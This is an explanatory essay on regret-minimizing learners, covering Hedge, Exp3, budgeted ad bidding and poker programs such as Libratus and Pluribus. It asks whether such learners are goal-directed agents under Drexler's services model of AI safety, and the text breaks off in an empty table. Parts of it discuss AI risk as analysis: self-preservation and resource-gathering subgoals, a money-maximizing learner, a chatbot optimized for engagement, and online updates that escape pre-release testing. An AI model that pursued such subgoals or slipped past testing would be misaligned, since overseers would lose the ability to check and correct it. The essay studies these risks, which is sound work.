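# Does a Regret-Minimizing Learner Count as a Goal-Directed Agent?

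## The dispute and the terms it needs

A regret-minimizing learner is an algorithm that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, records how the options have performed, and shifts toward those that have done well. Over a long run, it does nearly as well as it would have by choosing the single best option every time, whatever its opponents do. The idea dates to James Hannan's work in 1957, and firms now use algorithms based on it every day, mainly to buy advertising.

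When someone opens a web page, an advertising platform may auction the ad space on it before the page loads. An advertiser who wants to enter thousands of these auctions a day uses a program to bid. The program submits a bid, receives the result and adjusts its next bid, and many of its rivals are programs that do the same. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms, and that many marketplaces offer them to participants as a product. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, cites a 2015 study by Nekipelov and colleagues, who found that bidders on Microsoft's search engine Bing behaved largely as regret-minimizing learners would.

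One can see such a program as a tool, like a spreadsheet that places bids, or as an agent that pursues profit on the advertiser's behalf. The choice matters to a well-known proposal for making advanced AI safer, which relies on tools of roughly this kind and tries to avoid agents of a certain kind.

### Services instead of agents

Much writing on the risks of advanced AI starts from a single system that has a goal about the state of the world, plans far ahead and improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that general AI capability can instead come from a large collection of services, each performing a task for a client, and that these can include the service of developing new services. He called this model comprehensive AI services. In it, agents are "a class of service-providing products" that developers can build where they are useful, but progress does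 not depend on them.

Drexler's safety argument depends on tasks being bounded. A translation system, for example, takes in a text and puts out a translation, and then the task is over. It may draw on enormous knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but nothing in the task rewards influence over the state of the world next year. Drexler holds that essentially all practical work can take this form, with limits on scope and duration, and that a system built for such tasks has no use for the subgoals that worry safety researchers, such as self-preservation or gathering resources. Drexler's later essay *The Platform* argues that even planning a project that would span decades is a bounded task, because the planner's work ends when the plan exists, and people will discard most plans.

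Drexler accepts agents in general but hopes to do without a fairly specific kind: an opaque, self-modifying agent that pursues goals in the world and contains the machinery of its own development. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some kind of planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, and Drexler listed it among the services people want. In the 2019 report, Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. So showing that a bidding program fits some definition of "agent" settles little without also showing whether it belongs with the self-driving car or with the kind of agent Drexler wants to avoid.

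Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, doubted that services would stay bounded. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he predicted that efficiency would push humans out of the process until someone gave a merged system an unbounded goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Ngo also thought that the model poorly fits a system that can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. More than four years after the report, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* faulted it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler has kept the outline of his model in a recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which describes today's "agentic" workflows as ways of organizing task-focused behaviour rather than as autonomous goal pursuit.

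### Why a contest calls for learning during use

Drexler's examples mostly separate learning from use. Developers train a system on pooled data, test it and release it, and later release an improved version. Much of the safety case depends on this separation, since a system that does not change in use should behave as it did in testing. This works well for translation, because the text does not change in response to the translator's weaknesses.

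Suppose an advertiser's program always bids 6 cents for a slot worth 10. A rival who notices can win every slot worth having by bidding 7, leaving the program the rest. Hartline proves a general version. Against any deterministic rule, an adversary who can work out the rule's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The rule then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half of the maximum. The proof covers deterministic rules that learn as well as those that never change, so a learner must also randomize to have a guarantee against every opponent.

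In some games, randomness without learning is enough. If one player's gain is the other's loss, a frozen system can play an optimal mixture of moves, such as rock, paper and scissors with equal chance, and no opponent will beat it on average, though it will also gain nothing from a weak opponent. An advertising auction is different because it has many bidders with private valuations, and the best bid depends on what the others are doing that week. Retraining the system centrally every night helps only if the opponents change their strategies more slowly than that.

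Drexler's own analysis supports the same conclusion. In competitive tactical tasks, such as financial trading, he expects speed and quality of decision to favour direct AI control. The services model therefore creates demand for a product that learns while acting against opponents, without a person approving each move. Drexler accepts that one system can both learn and act, but most of the reassurance in his report comes from cases where learning and action are separate.

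### Regret as a quantity

Regret measures how well such a learner has done. Take the reward that each available action would have earned in every round, given the moves that the opponents actually made. Find the single action with the highest total, and subtract what the learner earned. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ in round $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the learner took, and $T$ is the number of rounds, then

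$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

The full name is external regret, which distinguishes it from several other versions; "regret" on its own means this one.

Five auctions are enough for a worked example. Each slot is worth 10 cents to the advertiser. The program can bid 3, 6 or 8 cents, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A win therefore earns 10 cents minus the bid, and a loss earns 0.

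| Round | Rival's bid | Reward of bidding 3 | Reward of bidding 6 | Reward of bidding 8 | Program's bid | Program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | 16 | 10 | | 10 |

The best fixed bid is 6, which would have earned 16 cents. The program earned 10 cents, so its regret is 6 cents, or 1.2 cents per round.

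The best fixed bid is a modest benchmark. A bidder with perfect foresight who could change bids every round would have earned 7 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 7 = 24 cents, for a regret of minus 8. The regret calculation also holds the rival's bids fixed at 2, 5, 5, 7 and 2. A rival who kept facing a bid of 6 might have bid 7 from the third round on, and the "best" fixed bid would then have earned 8 cents instead of 16. External regret leaves out such reactions, which will matter a good deal to the question of how far ahead the learner looks.

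A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so that average regret goes to zero. The name is a little generous, since total regret may go on rising for ever. For Hedge, a simple rule that picks high-scoring actions with higher probability, Hartline gives a bound on expected regret per round of

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

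with $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and rewards between 0 and $h$. In the auction above $k$ is 3 and $h$ is 7. After 100 auctions the bound is about 1.5 cents per round, which is not much of a promise when the best fixed bid earns around 3. After 10,000 auctions it is about 0.15 cents. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, notes that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

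This version of the guarantee assumes that the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned, so the platform would have to reveal the rival's bid. It also assumes that an action affects the payoff of its own round only. A budget breaks that second assumption, because money spent now is unavailable later. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, explain that in the worst case no method can keep a budgeted bidder's regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They study the method that very large advertising platforms favour for such bidders. It multiplies the value of the slot by a factor, lowers the factor after overspending and raises it after underspending. This method learns but lacks a no-regret guarantee of the kind just defined, so anyone judging a real bidding product should check whether it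 has one.

"Regret" here means a quantity, not a feeling. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) calls it "a central performance measure", and anyone who has the auction log can compute it. Specialists sometimes use the word in its everyday sense, as when *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains the formula as how much "we regret" having missed the best action. But the 6 cents above imply no state of mind, and the program need not even calculate them, since Hedge stores only a running total for each action.

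"Regret-minimizing" describes a proven result about an algorithm, and it does not follow that low regret is the algorithm's goal. Low regret alone doesn't show how an algorithm works, because strategic reasoning and a simple tally of scores can both produce it. Hartline calls no-regret, in a sense, a lower bound on rationality, since a player who works out the rational best response satisfies it too.

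### The two opening positions

The case for calling the bidding program a goal-directed agent starts with how it runs. It carries its record from one auction into the next and keeps bidding for as long as there are slots to buy, whereas a translation ends with the last sentence. It also keeps its cumulative reward close to that of the best fixed bid while other parties try to take that reward away. People often recognize goal pursuit by putting obstacles in a system's path and watching whether it reaches the same result by another route. For the bidding program, a proof guarantees that the reward stays close to that benchmark under every possible sequence of obstacles. The reward is also money, and one of Drexler's examples of a dangerous system is a learner with access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts.

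The case against calling the program a goal-directed agent rests on how it works within a single round. Its three possible bids are fixed. It reads three totals, turns them into probabilities and draws a bid. It has no model of its rival and makes no forecast. In the classical problem as Hartline states it, actions don't affect later payoffs, so the program has nothing to plan for. A theorem known before the program runs limits how far its earnings can fall short of the benchmark. The program is very different from the opaque, self-modifying agent that Drexler has in mind.

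Both cases rest on weaker support than they appear to. A program can run indefinitely without looking ahead, since it can consider only the current auction each time, even over a million auctions. The theorem limits the program's shortfall in reward but doesn't restrict how the program earns that reward. If one of the three actions harmed a bystander and earned the highest reward by a clear margin in every round, the theorem would ensure that the program took that action almost every time. The small menu of actions is also specific to this example. In another application, the menu could contain whole strategies or, if the learner is a language model, anything the model can write.

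### What a judge has to ask

The two sides could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree, because they differ over which facts would make it goal-directed. Splitting the question up makes it easier to judge a particular learner. The discussion below covers whose behaviour the goal should explain before it turns to goals, because an answer about goals means little until that is clear.

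1. Which part of the system is under judgement? The rule that updates the scores, the bidding behaviour at a given moment and the whole arrangement of program, advertiser and platform may well deserve different verdicts.
2. What goal, if any, explains the behaviour? A useful test has to be one that a mere tally of scores could fail.
3. What is the horizon? This is how far into the future the system weighs the effects of its present action, and hours of operation are no guide to it.
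4. What memory does the learner need? Three totals suffice in the example. Other learners store much more, possibly including a world model, an internal representation from which they can predict the effects of their actions.
5. How predictable is the learner, and who profits from that? Zhao recounts a result by Braverman and colleagues: an auctioneer who knows that a bidder uses one of several common no-regret algorithms can vary the auction so as to leave that bidder with nothing. Yet Fikioris and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the budget rule described above resists such manipulation although it is fully deterministic.
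6. What is the learner's reach? The same update rule can control three bids on an advertising slot or an account with access to the open internet.

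## What the learner does in each round

None of these questions has an answer until it is clear exactly what the program executes. Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is the standard no-regret learner, and all of it fits into a few lines of Python:

```
score = {a: 0 for a in actions}                        # line 1
for t in range(T):
    weights = [exp(eta * score[a]) for a in actions]   # line 2
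    choice = random.choices(actions, weights)[0]       # line 3
    outcome = play(choice)                             # line 4
    for a in actions:
        score[a] += reward(a, outcome)                 # line 5
```

Here `actions` is a fixed menu, such as bids of 3, 6 and 8 cents. Line 1 gives every action a score of zero. Line 2 multiplies each score by a number called the learning rate (`eta`, or $\eta$) and exponentiates the result to get the action's weight. Line 3 draws one action at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and line 4 submits it. Line 5 then raises the score of every action by the reward that it would have earned this round, including the actions that the program did not choose. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) states the rule in the same form. The probability of action $a$ in round $t$ is

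$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\, S_{t-1}(a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\eta\, S_{t-1}(b)\right)}, \qquad S_{t-1}(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} r_s(a).$$

The learning rate sets how strongly the program favours whichever action is ahead. At a rate of zero, it would always choose uniformly at random, while at a very high rate it would almost always play the current leader. In between, each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of choosing an action by $e^{\eta}$.

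Take two actions, A and B, and a learning rate of 0.5. Over three rounds, A would earn 1, 1 and 0, and B would earn 0, 0 and 1.

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | | | |

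After three rounds the learner has an expected total of 1.39. Always playing A would have earned 2, so the expected regret is 0.61.

The probabilities in rounds 2 and 4 are the same because only the gap between the scores matters. The order of the wins has no effect either. If B had won the first round and A the next two, the scores before round 4 would still be 2 and 1. A person might suspect after round 3 that B had started to do better, but Hedge has no way to detect such a change.

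### Why regret stays small

The proof uses the total weight $W$ of all the actions. With $k$ actions, $W$ starts at $k$, because every score starts at zero and $e^0 = 1$. If the best action earns a total of $G^*$ over $T$ rounds, its final weight is $\exp(\eta G^*)$, so the final value of $W$ is at least that large.

On the other hand, $W$ can grow only about as fast as the learner earns. In each round, the weight of action $a$ grows by a factor of $\exp(\eta r_t(a))$, so the total grows by

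$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{\eta r_t(a)}.$$

This is an average taken with the learner's own probabilities. For a small learning rate, its logarithm is close to $\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the learner's expected reward in that round. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities that *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) uses for the same purpose, limits the excess to $\eta^2/8$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the rounds and writing $G$ for the learner's expected total gives

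$$\eta G^* - \ln k \;\le\; \eta G + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G^* - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln k}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

If any one action has earned high rewards, the total weight must have risen, and it can rise only if the learner has earned rewards too. This holds wherever the rewards come from.

The term $\ln k/\eta$ accounts for the learner starting without knowing which action is best, and it shrinks as the learning rate $\eta$ rises. The term $\eta T/8$ accounts for overreacting and grows with $\eta$. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln k / T}$, where the bound becomes $\sqrt{(T \ln k)/2}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.043 and each term is about 54. Regret is then at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. Increasing the number of actions to 1,000 raises the bound to only about 186.

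Hartline's version of the bound, quoted earlier, would give 303 for the same case because its proof is looser. A designer who does not know the number of rounds in advance can lower the learning rate as the rounds go by. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) gives a bound for that version, which is about 152 here.

They also found that this version does much better when the environment is not hostile. Suppose the rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best of ten actions leads every other by an average of 0.5 per round. Their theorem implies that the expected shortfall against that action stays below about 69, however many rounds are played. The program never checks whether its environment is hostile. The same code produces cautious behaviour in one environment and quick commitment in another, so neither behaviour by itself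 shows judgement.

### What the bound does not promise

A learner can have low regret and still earn little reward. If the best of the ten actions would have earned only 200 over the 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees the learner an expected reward of only 93. An advertiser whose possible bids all lose money will also lose money using Hedge.

The bound is also weak for the early rounds. At the learning rate of 0.043, the same formula allows a regret of 54 in the first 100 rounds, which is more than half of the maximum possible reward. The bound applies to expected reward, and random draws can move the actual total by dozens of points over the full run.

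Hedge can also miss a simple pattern. Suppose A pays 1 in every odd round and B pays 1 in every even round, for 10,000 rounds. Alternating between them to match the pattern would earn 10,000, while always playing A or always playing B would earn 5,000. Hedge, with a learning rate suited to two actions and this many rounds, earns about 4,971. Its regret is only about 29, but it never learns to alternate, because its scores don't record the order in which rewards arrived.

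The discussion of how far ahead the learner looks covers policy regret, which, unlike external regret, accounts for the opponent's reactions.

### Why the learner must randomize

A rule that always plays the option with the highest score so far does much worse than Hedge on the alternating rewards. Suppose the rule chooses B whenever the scores are tied. It plays B in the first round, but A gives the reward. A now leads, so the rule plays A in the second round, but B gives the reward. The scores are tied again and the cycle repeats. Over 10,000 rounds, the rule earns nothing, while Hedge earns 4,971.

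Every deterministic rule has a sequence like this, as Hartline's argument showed. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, adds that the opponent can write out the whole sequence before the contest starts, by running the rule's code and giving each chosen action nothing and the others the full reward. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the rule must have chosen some action at most 1,000 times. That action would have earned at least 9,000, so the rule, which earned nothing, has a regret of at least 9,000, while Hedge's is at most 107.

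A learner can still have high regret with a better forecast. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) consider a player who predicts the opponent's next move with a sequence model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and plays the best reply. They prove that, for any such model, some game and sequence of moves produce high regret, because the best reply is deterministic. Adding noise to the reply can fix this for suitable predictors, some of which closely imitate Hedge.

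The randomness only has to hide the draw itself. In *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) let the environment set the rewards after seeing the learner's probabilities, and the bound still holds. Their version of Hedge is deterministic, like a gambler who divides a stake among several friends' bets in proportion to the friends' weights. An advertiser has to submit one bid and can't divide its choice among several, so it draws one at random instead.

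### When the learner sees only its own reward

Line 5 of the program needs the reward of every action, which auctions often don't reveal. In *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions*, Potfer, Baudry and colleagues (2025) study electricity producers who bid in the same market day after day. In one version, a producer learns how much it sold, and learns the price only if it sold something. In another, modelled on reserve markets in countries including Germany and France, the market publishes all the winning bids. They prove that publishing the winning bids lets regret grow as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, rather than as $T^{2/3}$, so the auctioneer's disclosure policy affects how well the bidder's program can learn.

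When the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, researchers call the problem a bandit, after the slot machine. Adding up the observed rewards would be a misleading way to compare actions, because each total depends on how often the learner tried that action. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B always gives 0.6, and the learner plays A in 90 rounds and B in 10. The totals are 45 for A and 6 for B, even though B is the better action.

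Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, corrects for this by dividing each observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action. It leaves the other scores unchanged. In the example, each play of B now adds 0.6/0.1 = 6 to B's score, and ten plays add 60. Each play of A adds 0.5/0.9, and ninety plays add 50. B comes out ahead, as it should. In general, an action with probability $p$ and reward $r$ has an expected entry of

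$$p \cdot \frac{r}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = r,$$

so the recorded score is right on average, though it can be badly wrong on any one occasion.

Such estimates bring in exploration, which Hedge has no need of. Under full feedback the program learns the same thing whatever it plays. Under bandit feedback, an action that it does not play reveals nothing, and a bad start could bury a good action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, therefore mix in some uniform play. With $K$ actions, weights $w_i$ and a mixing share $\gamma$, the probability of action $i$ is

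$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, $\gamma$ is set to about 0.037. The program then picks an action uniformly at random in roughly 370 rounds, and no action's probability falls below 0.37%. If an action at that minimum earns a reward of 1, the program records it as 273. The update divides this by a large constant before exponentiating, so a single draw can multiply an action's weight by at most $e$, or about 2.7. The regret bound is about 1,262, or 0.13 a round, nearly twelve times the bound under full feedback.

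The uniform draws are optional. Slivkins shows that a version that counts costs instead of rewards achieves its bound on expected regret without them, because exponential weights never fall to zero and the ordinary draw therefore tries every action occasionally. In *Explore no more*, Neu (2015) proves guarantees that hold with high probability, not only in expectation, by using a modified estimate in place of forced exploration. Neu also notes that forced exploration can hurt performance when many of the actions are bad.

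Exp3 still bids 3 cents now and then, long after 6 cents has proved better, because its formula gives the 3-cent bid a positive probability. An observer might think the program is investigating its rival, but it doesn't calculate what a trial bid would reveal or whether the information is worth the cost.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics began in game theory. In 1956, David Blackwell published a theorem on repeated games with vector payoffs, which yields a no-regret strategy. Hannan's paper followed in 1957, and researchers still call a player "Hannan-consistent" if its average regret tends to zero with probability 1.

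Computer scientists came to the idea through prediction. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) credits Vladimir Vovk with first proposing exponential weights, in 1990. The weighted majority algorithm, from a 1994 paper by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, combines several experts' yes-or-no predictions by a weighted vote and cuts the weight of each expert who is wrong. It is deterministic and is guaranteed to make at most slightly more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. Freund and Schapire replaced the vote with proportional shares and extended the method to any bounded loss. They then worked out the bandit case with Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi.

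Freund and Schapire call their learner an "allocation agent". In this literature, "agent" means whatever makes the choices, and they draw no conclusion about goals from the term.

### What the code contains

An inventory of the program is short enough to give in full.

| Item | Who or what sets it | Does it change during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of actions | Designer or customer | No |
| Reward formula | Designer, with the customer's valuation and the auction's rules | No |
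| Learning rate, and the mixing share in Exp3 | Designer | No, or on a schedule fixed in advance |
| One score per action | Line 5 | Every round |
| Probabilities | Line 2, from the scores | The program recomputes them every round |
| State of the random number generator | The computer | Every round |

The scores are all the program learns. It stores no list of past rounds and no description of the rival. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) treats the scores as the learner's "state", which an opponent can exploit, as the discussion of predictability explains. In Hedge, the program's own past choices don't directly affect the scores, because line 5 updates every action in the same way whichever one the program played. If someone had secretly replaced its bids for a week but reported the rival's bids correctly, and the rival had bid the same regardless,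 the scores at the end of the week would have been the same. In Exp3, however, the program's choice determines which score changes.

The reward comes from outside the learner. In the auction, the advertiser states that a slot is worth 10 cents, the auction's rules determine who wins and what the winner pays, and a programmer has written the formula that subtracts the price from that value. Potfer and colleagues likewise assume that electricity producers' valuations are known from the start and never change. Nothing in Hedge favours money or winning, so if the programmer put a minus sign in front of the reward, the same code would settle on the worst bid as reliably as it had settled on the best.

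The code also has no term for future rounds. A planner would need to estimate the rewards still to come after each possible choice, or how the rival will respond, but line 2 reads only past rewards. The number of rounds, $T$, enters through the learning rate, but it only sets how quickly the program shifts between actions and gives no weight to later rewards. Exp3's designers included exploration because it improves later rewards, but the program just applies the exploration constant they chose.

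The reward formula could still include foresight. If an advertiser scored each bid by a forecast of what the new customer would spend over the following year, Hedge would add up those forecasts as it adds up cents, and the foresight would come from the forecasting model.

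## Choosing which part of the system to judge

Whether that forecasting model belongs to the learner is up to the person judging it. The learner weighs effects a year ahead only if it includes the model. The rest of the arrangement raises the same choice, and there are four main places to draw the line:

- **The action rule at one moment.** This is lines 2 and 3 of the code, with the scores fixed at their current values.
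- **The action rule together with its update.** This is all five lines, running over many auctions.
- **The training process.** This is whatever produced the action rule. In Hedge the update does this job during use, while a poker program may train for days before its first real hand.
- **The firm.** It chose the menu and the reward, and it can switch the program off.

Suppose the bidder that can offer 3, 6 or 8 cents for a slot worth 10 faces a rival that bids 5 cents in the first 100 auctions and 7 cents in the next 1,000. After the first 100, the scores for its three bids are 0, 400 and 200. With a learning rate of 0.05, the odds of bidding 6 rather than 8 are about 22,000 to 1. At that point, someone copies the program and deletes line 5 from the copy, so the copy's scores never change again.

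The copy keeps bidding 6 and loses nearly every auction. The original also loses at first, but a bid of 8 would earn 2 cents each time, so its score for 8 catches up with its score for 6 after 100 auctions. After 120 auctions, it bids 8 about 88% of the time. Over all 1,000 auctions it earns about 1,800 cents, while a constant bid of 8 would earn 2,000. Only the original finds another way to earn its reward when the rival blocks the first one, yet the two had identical scores and bidding probabilities when the copy was made.

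If we judge the whole firm, it easily counts as goal-directed, but this doesn't tell us whether the learner does, because an advertiser using a spreadsheet would also want profit and plan to get it. Drexler warns that wide boundaries can also mislead. Software that serves its customers well tends to survive and attract resources, so a whole economy of services can drift toward self-preservation without any one service aiming at it. He calls such drifts "tropisms" and compares seeing a will in them to attributing a will to an ecosystem.

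### Drexler's separation of learning from competence

Drexler judges only the released product. He notes that "intelligent" can mean able to learn, as when people say it of a child, or able to perform, as when they say it of an expert. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Learning and performance are intertwined in humans, but the software that customers receive need not contain the learning algorithm that produced it.

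Drexler applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a training program runs a system many times, scores its behaviour and adjusts it to score higher. Writers on AI safety sometimes treat the whole arrangement as one agent seeking reward. Drexler objects that this merges the developers, the training program and the trained agent. The training program only gives out rewards, and the trained agent can work without receiving any. He also doubts that the rewards measure anything the agent values. Researchers who trained agents on several Atari games had to keep adjusting the scores to get useful training signals, because they couldn't simply scale the scores and add them up.

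The separation leaves time to test each upgrade before release. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that pool their experience. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need. If engineers promptly fix the cause of each new error, the chance that a particular car encounters that error is at most $1/N$. A car that learned alone would improve more slowly, and nobody would have tested what it learned. This is a good argument that separation is often useful, though it doesn't show that every service will have it.

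### A learner with no release between versions

Hedge can be divided in the same way. Line 5 acts as the training program, and lines 2 and 3 act as the trained agent. The frozen copy kept bidding without any reward, as Drexler says trained agents can. But Hedge runs both parts in every auction. Over 10,000 auctions, it bids from 10,000 successive sets of scores, and nobody tests a new set before Hedge uses it.

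Drexler concedes that although distinctions between system levels offer means of control, "levels can be collapsed", and that having those means does not rule out accidents or abuse. A commercial chatbot mentioned in his report, XiaoIce, seems to be an example. Its training objectives included supportive emotional relationships with users and the longest possible conversations. Drexler observed that it met these objectives very well and was continuing to learn.

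The importance of the missing release depends on what the update can change. The bidder's update changes three scores. A tester can enter any scores into line 2 beforehand and see the resulting probabilities, and every later version of the program will be some mixture of the same three bids. If the update instead changes the weights of a large neural network, the tester has no such short list of possible behaviours.

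A designer can also put the release back. Suppose the program keeps its probabilities fixed for $B$ rounds, adds up what each action would have earned over that batch, and then updates once. The earlier proof still works if each batch counts as one large round, with rewards between 0 and $B$. There are $T/B$ such rounds, so with a suitable learning rate the bound on regret becomes

$$B\sqrt{\frac{(T/B)\ln k}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{B\,T\ln k}{2}}.$$

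Waiting $B$ rounds between updates therefore multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{B}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, updating every 100 rounds raises the bound from 107 to 1,073, or about 0.11 per round. Over a million rounds with an update every 1,000, the bound is about 0.034 per round, and this per-round figure keeps falling as the run gets longer. A bidder that updates once a night, after a test, can still be a no-regret learner. Waiting for the test slows its learning, however, which the advertiser may find hard to accept if competitors update after every auction.

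### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo's doubts also apply to released products. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argued that the first strongly superhuman AI would probably be an open-ended agent. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they learned by interacting fairly freely with the world. Many researchers hope to repeat this by training agents with reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Ngo thought that using such agents as "services" would not make them bounded in the way Drexler predicts. A customer can limit an agent's task without changing what training produced.

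Ngo also worried that the word "service" could be applied too broadly. In the model, each service must perform a specific, known task. Otherwise, he noted, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and their combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

Drexler replies that human-like skills don't bring human-like goals. A system could learn any number of bounded tasks through curiosity and imitation without acquiring anything like a life goal. If open-ended training did produce a dangerous agent, developers could use its capabilities to build compact systems that keep the ability to learn but lack the dangerous goals and knowledge. He suspects that the contrary intuition comes from biology. In a later newsletter, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that every intelligence known so far arose through evolution, and that this has shaped people's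 intuitions about intelligence. He still grants that human-like learning in the world brings special risks, because flexible action can serve political manipulation or disrupt a battlefield.

Neither offers a decisive experiment. Ngo extrapolates from a single species and Drexler from the engineering practice of his time. The objection is weak for Hedge, because its training leaves behind only a few scores. It is much stronger against a system that keeps training a large network by reinforcement while serving customers. Drexler's reply is also weaker for such a system, since it relies on developers having a chance to build and check something safer between training and use.

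### Regret minimization before the contest

Poker programs do most of their regret minimization before the contest. Poker players can't see one another's cards, so they need a strategy that includes bluffing, but not too often. In 2007, researchers introduced counterfactual regret minimization, a method for computing such strategies. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper about a language model that plays poker, calls the method a major breakthrough for the field.

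The program plays simulated hands against a copy of itself, choosing actions at random at first. After a hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and uses its knowledge of both strategies to work out what the other available actions would have earned. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use. It then favours actions with high totals. In the standard version, actions with negative totals get a probability of zero, and the others get probabilities in proportion to their totals. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the program calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time.

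Each decision point has its own regret minimizer. Keeping regret low at all of them keeps it low for the whole game, measured against the best fixed strategy for that game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies used during training approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In 2015, the program Cepheus came close to such an equilibrium for a simple two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

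Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far larger, with about $10^{161}$ decision points. In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of it against four top professionals over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) a hand, or about 17,600 in all, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). The project used about 25 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017) attributes 13 million of these to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the strategy computed in advance, 3 million to calculations during play and 3 million to improvements during the match. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives a different figure, around 15 million core hours to develop the strategies.

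Its successor, Pluribus, played six-player poker and needed far less computing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that computing the strategy Pluribus prepared in advance took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, at a cost of about $144. Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.025. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. With six players, the method no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium, so these results are the main evidence that the strategy is good.

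### What adapted during play

Brown and Sandholm call the strategy computed in advance the "blueprint". It is the kind of fixed object that Drexler's argument requires, and they could test it before the match. Libratus's raw blueprint lost to the best earlier program by 0.008 big blinds a hand, within the margin of error. When Libratus also did detailed calculation during each hand, it won by 0.063.

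That extra calculation was also a form of counterfactual regret minimization. After the early betting, both programs built a finer model of the current situation and ran the calculation on it, again against simulated opponents. In Pluribus this took between 1 and 33 seconds. Its model let each player switch among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. The result depended on the bets so far in that hand, but Pluribus did not adapt to how its opponents tended to play.

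Libratus did change during the match. Each day it analyzed which opening-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far these were from the sizes in its blueprint. Overnight it computed responses to some of them and added those that had converged well enough by morning. The professionals' bets determined which gaps it filled, but Brown and Sandholm designed the new responses to work against any opponent. *Learning to Play* (2026) says more generally that these algorithms don't exploit an opponent's weak play as a human would.

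| System | Where it minimized regret | Opponents in that calculation | What real opponents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
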